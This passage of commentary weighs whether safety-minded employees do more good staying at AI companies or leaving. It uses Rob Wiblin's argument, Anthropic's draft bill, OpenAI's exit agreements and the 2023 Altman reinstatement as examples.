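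Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, argues that having concerned people inside AI companies also helps because pressure from staff, journalists and experts has changed how the companies behave. He thinks this pressure works because many people there want to do the right thing and the companies fear losing talent. He urged Anthropic's employees to object to its draft federal bill, under which only the commerce secretary could ask a court to halt dangerous training. After the draft leaked and drew public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Wiblin thinks the change falls short because states still could not halt training themselves.

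The bill only modestly supports his argument. The criticism was public as well as internal, so outsiders can't tell how much the employees' criticism mattered. OpenAI's retreat on its exit agreements is a better example, but it required someone to leave, give up a large sum of money and talk to a reporter.

The most dramatic case of staff power had little to do with safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, and 95% of the employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. He was back within days. Employees can overrule a board when nearly all of them agree and threaten to leave. But they used that power to restore a chief executive the board no longer trusted, and several of the researchers most concerned about safety did not sign the letter.

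Leaving can also reduce the pressure that Wiblin wants. A resignation gets attention once, while an employee who stays can influence every launch if they keep objecting and the company keeps listening. If only the most worried people follow Bengio's advice, the remaining staff will be less worried on average and less likely to resist. If many people leave together, leaving may put more pressure on the lab, because it can replace one safety researcher much more easily than half of them.
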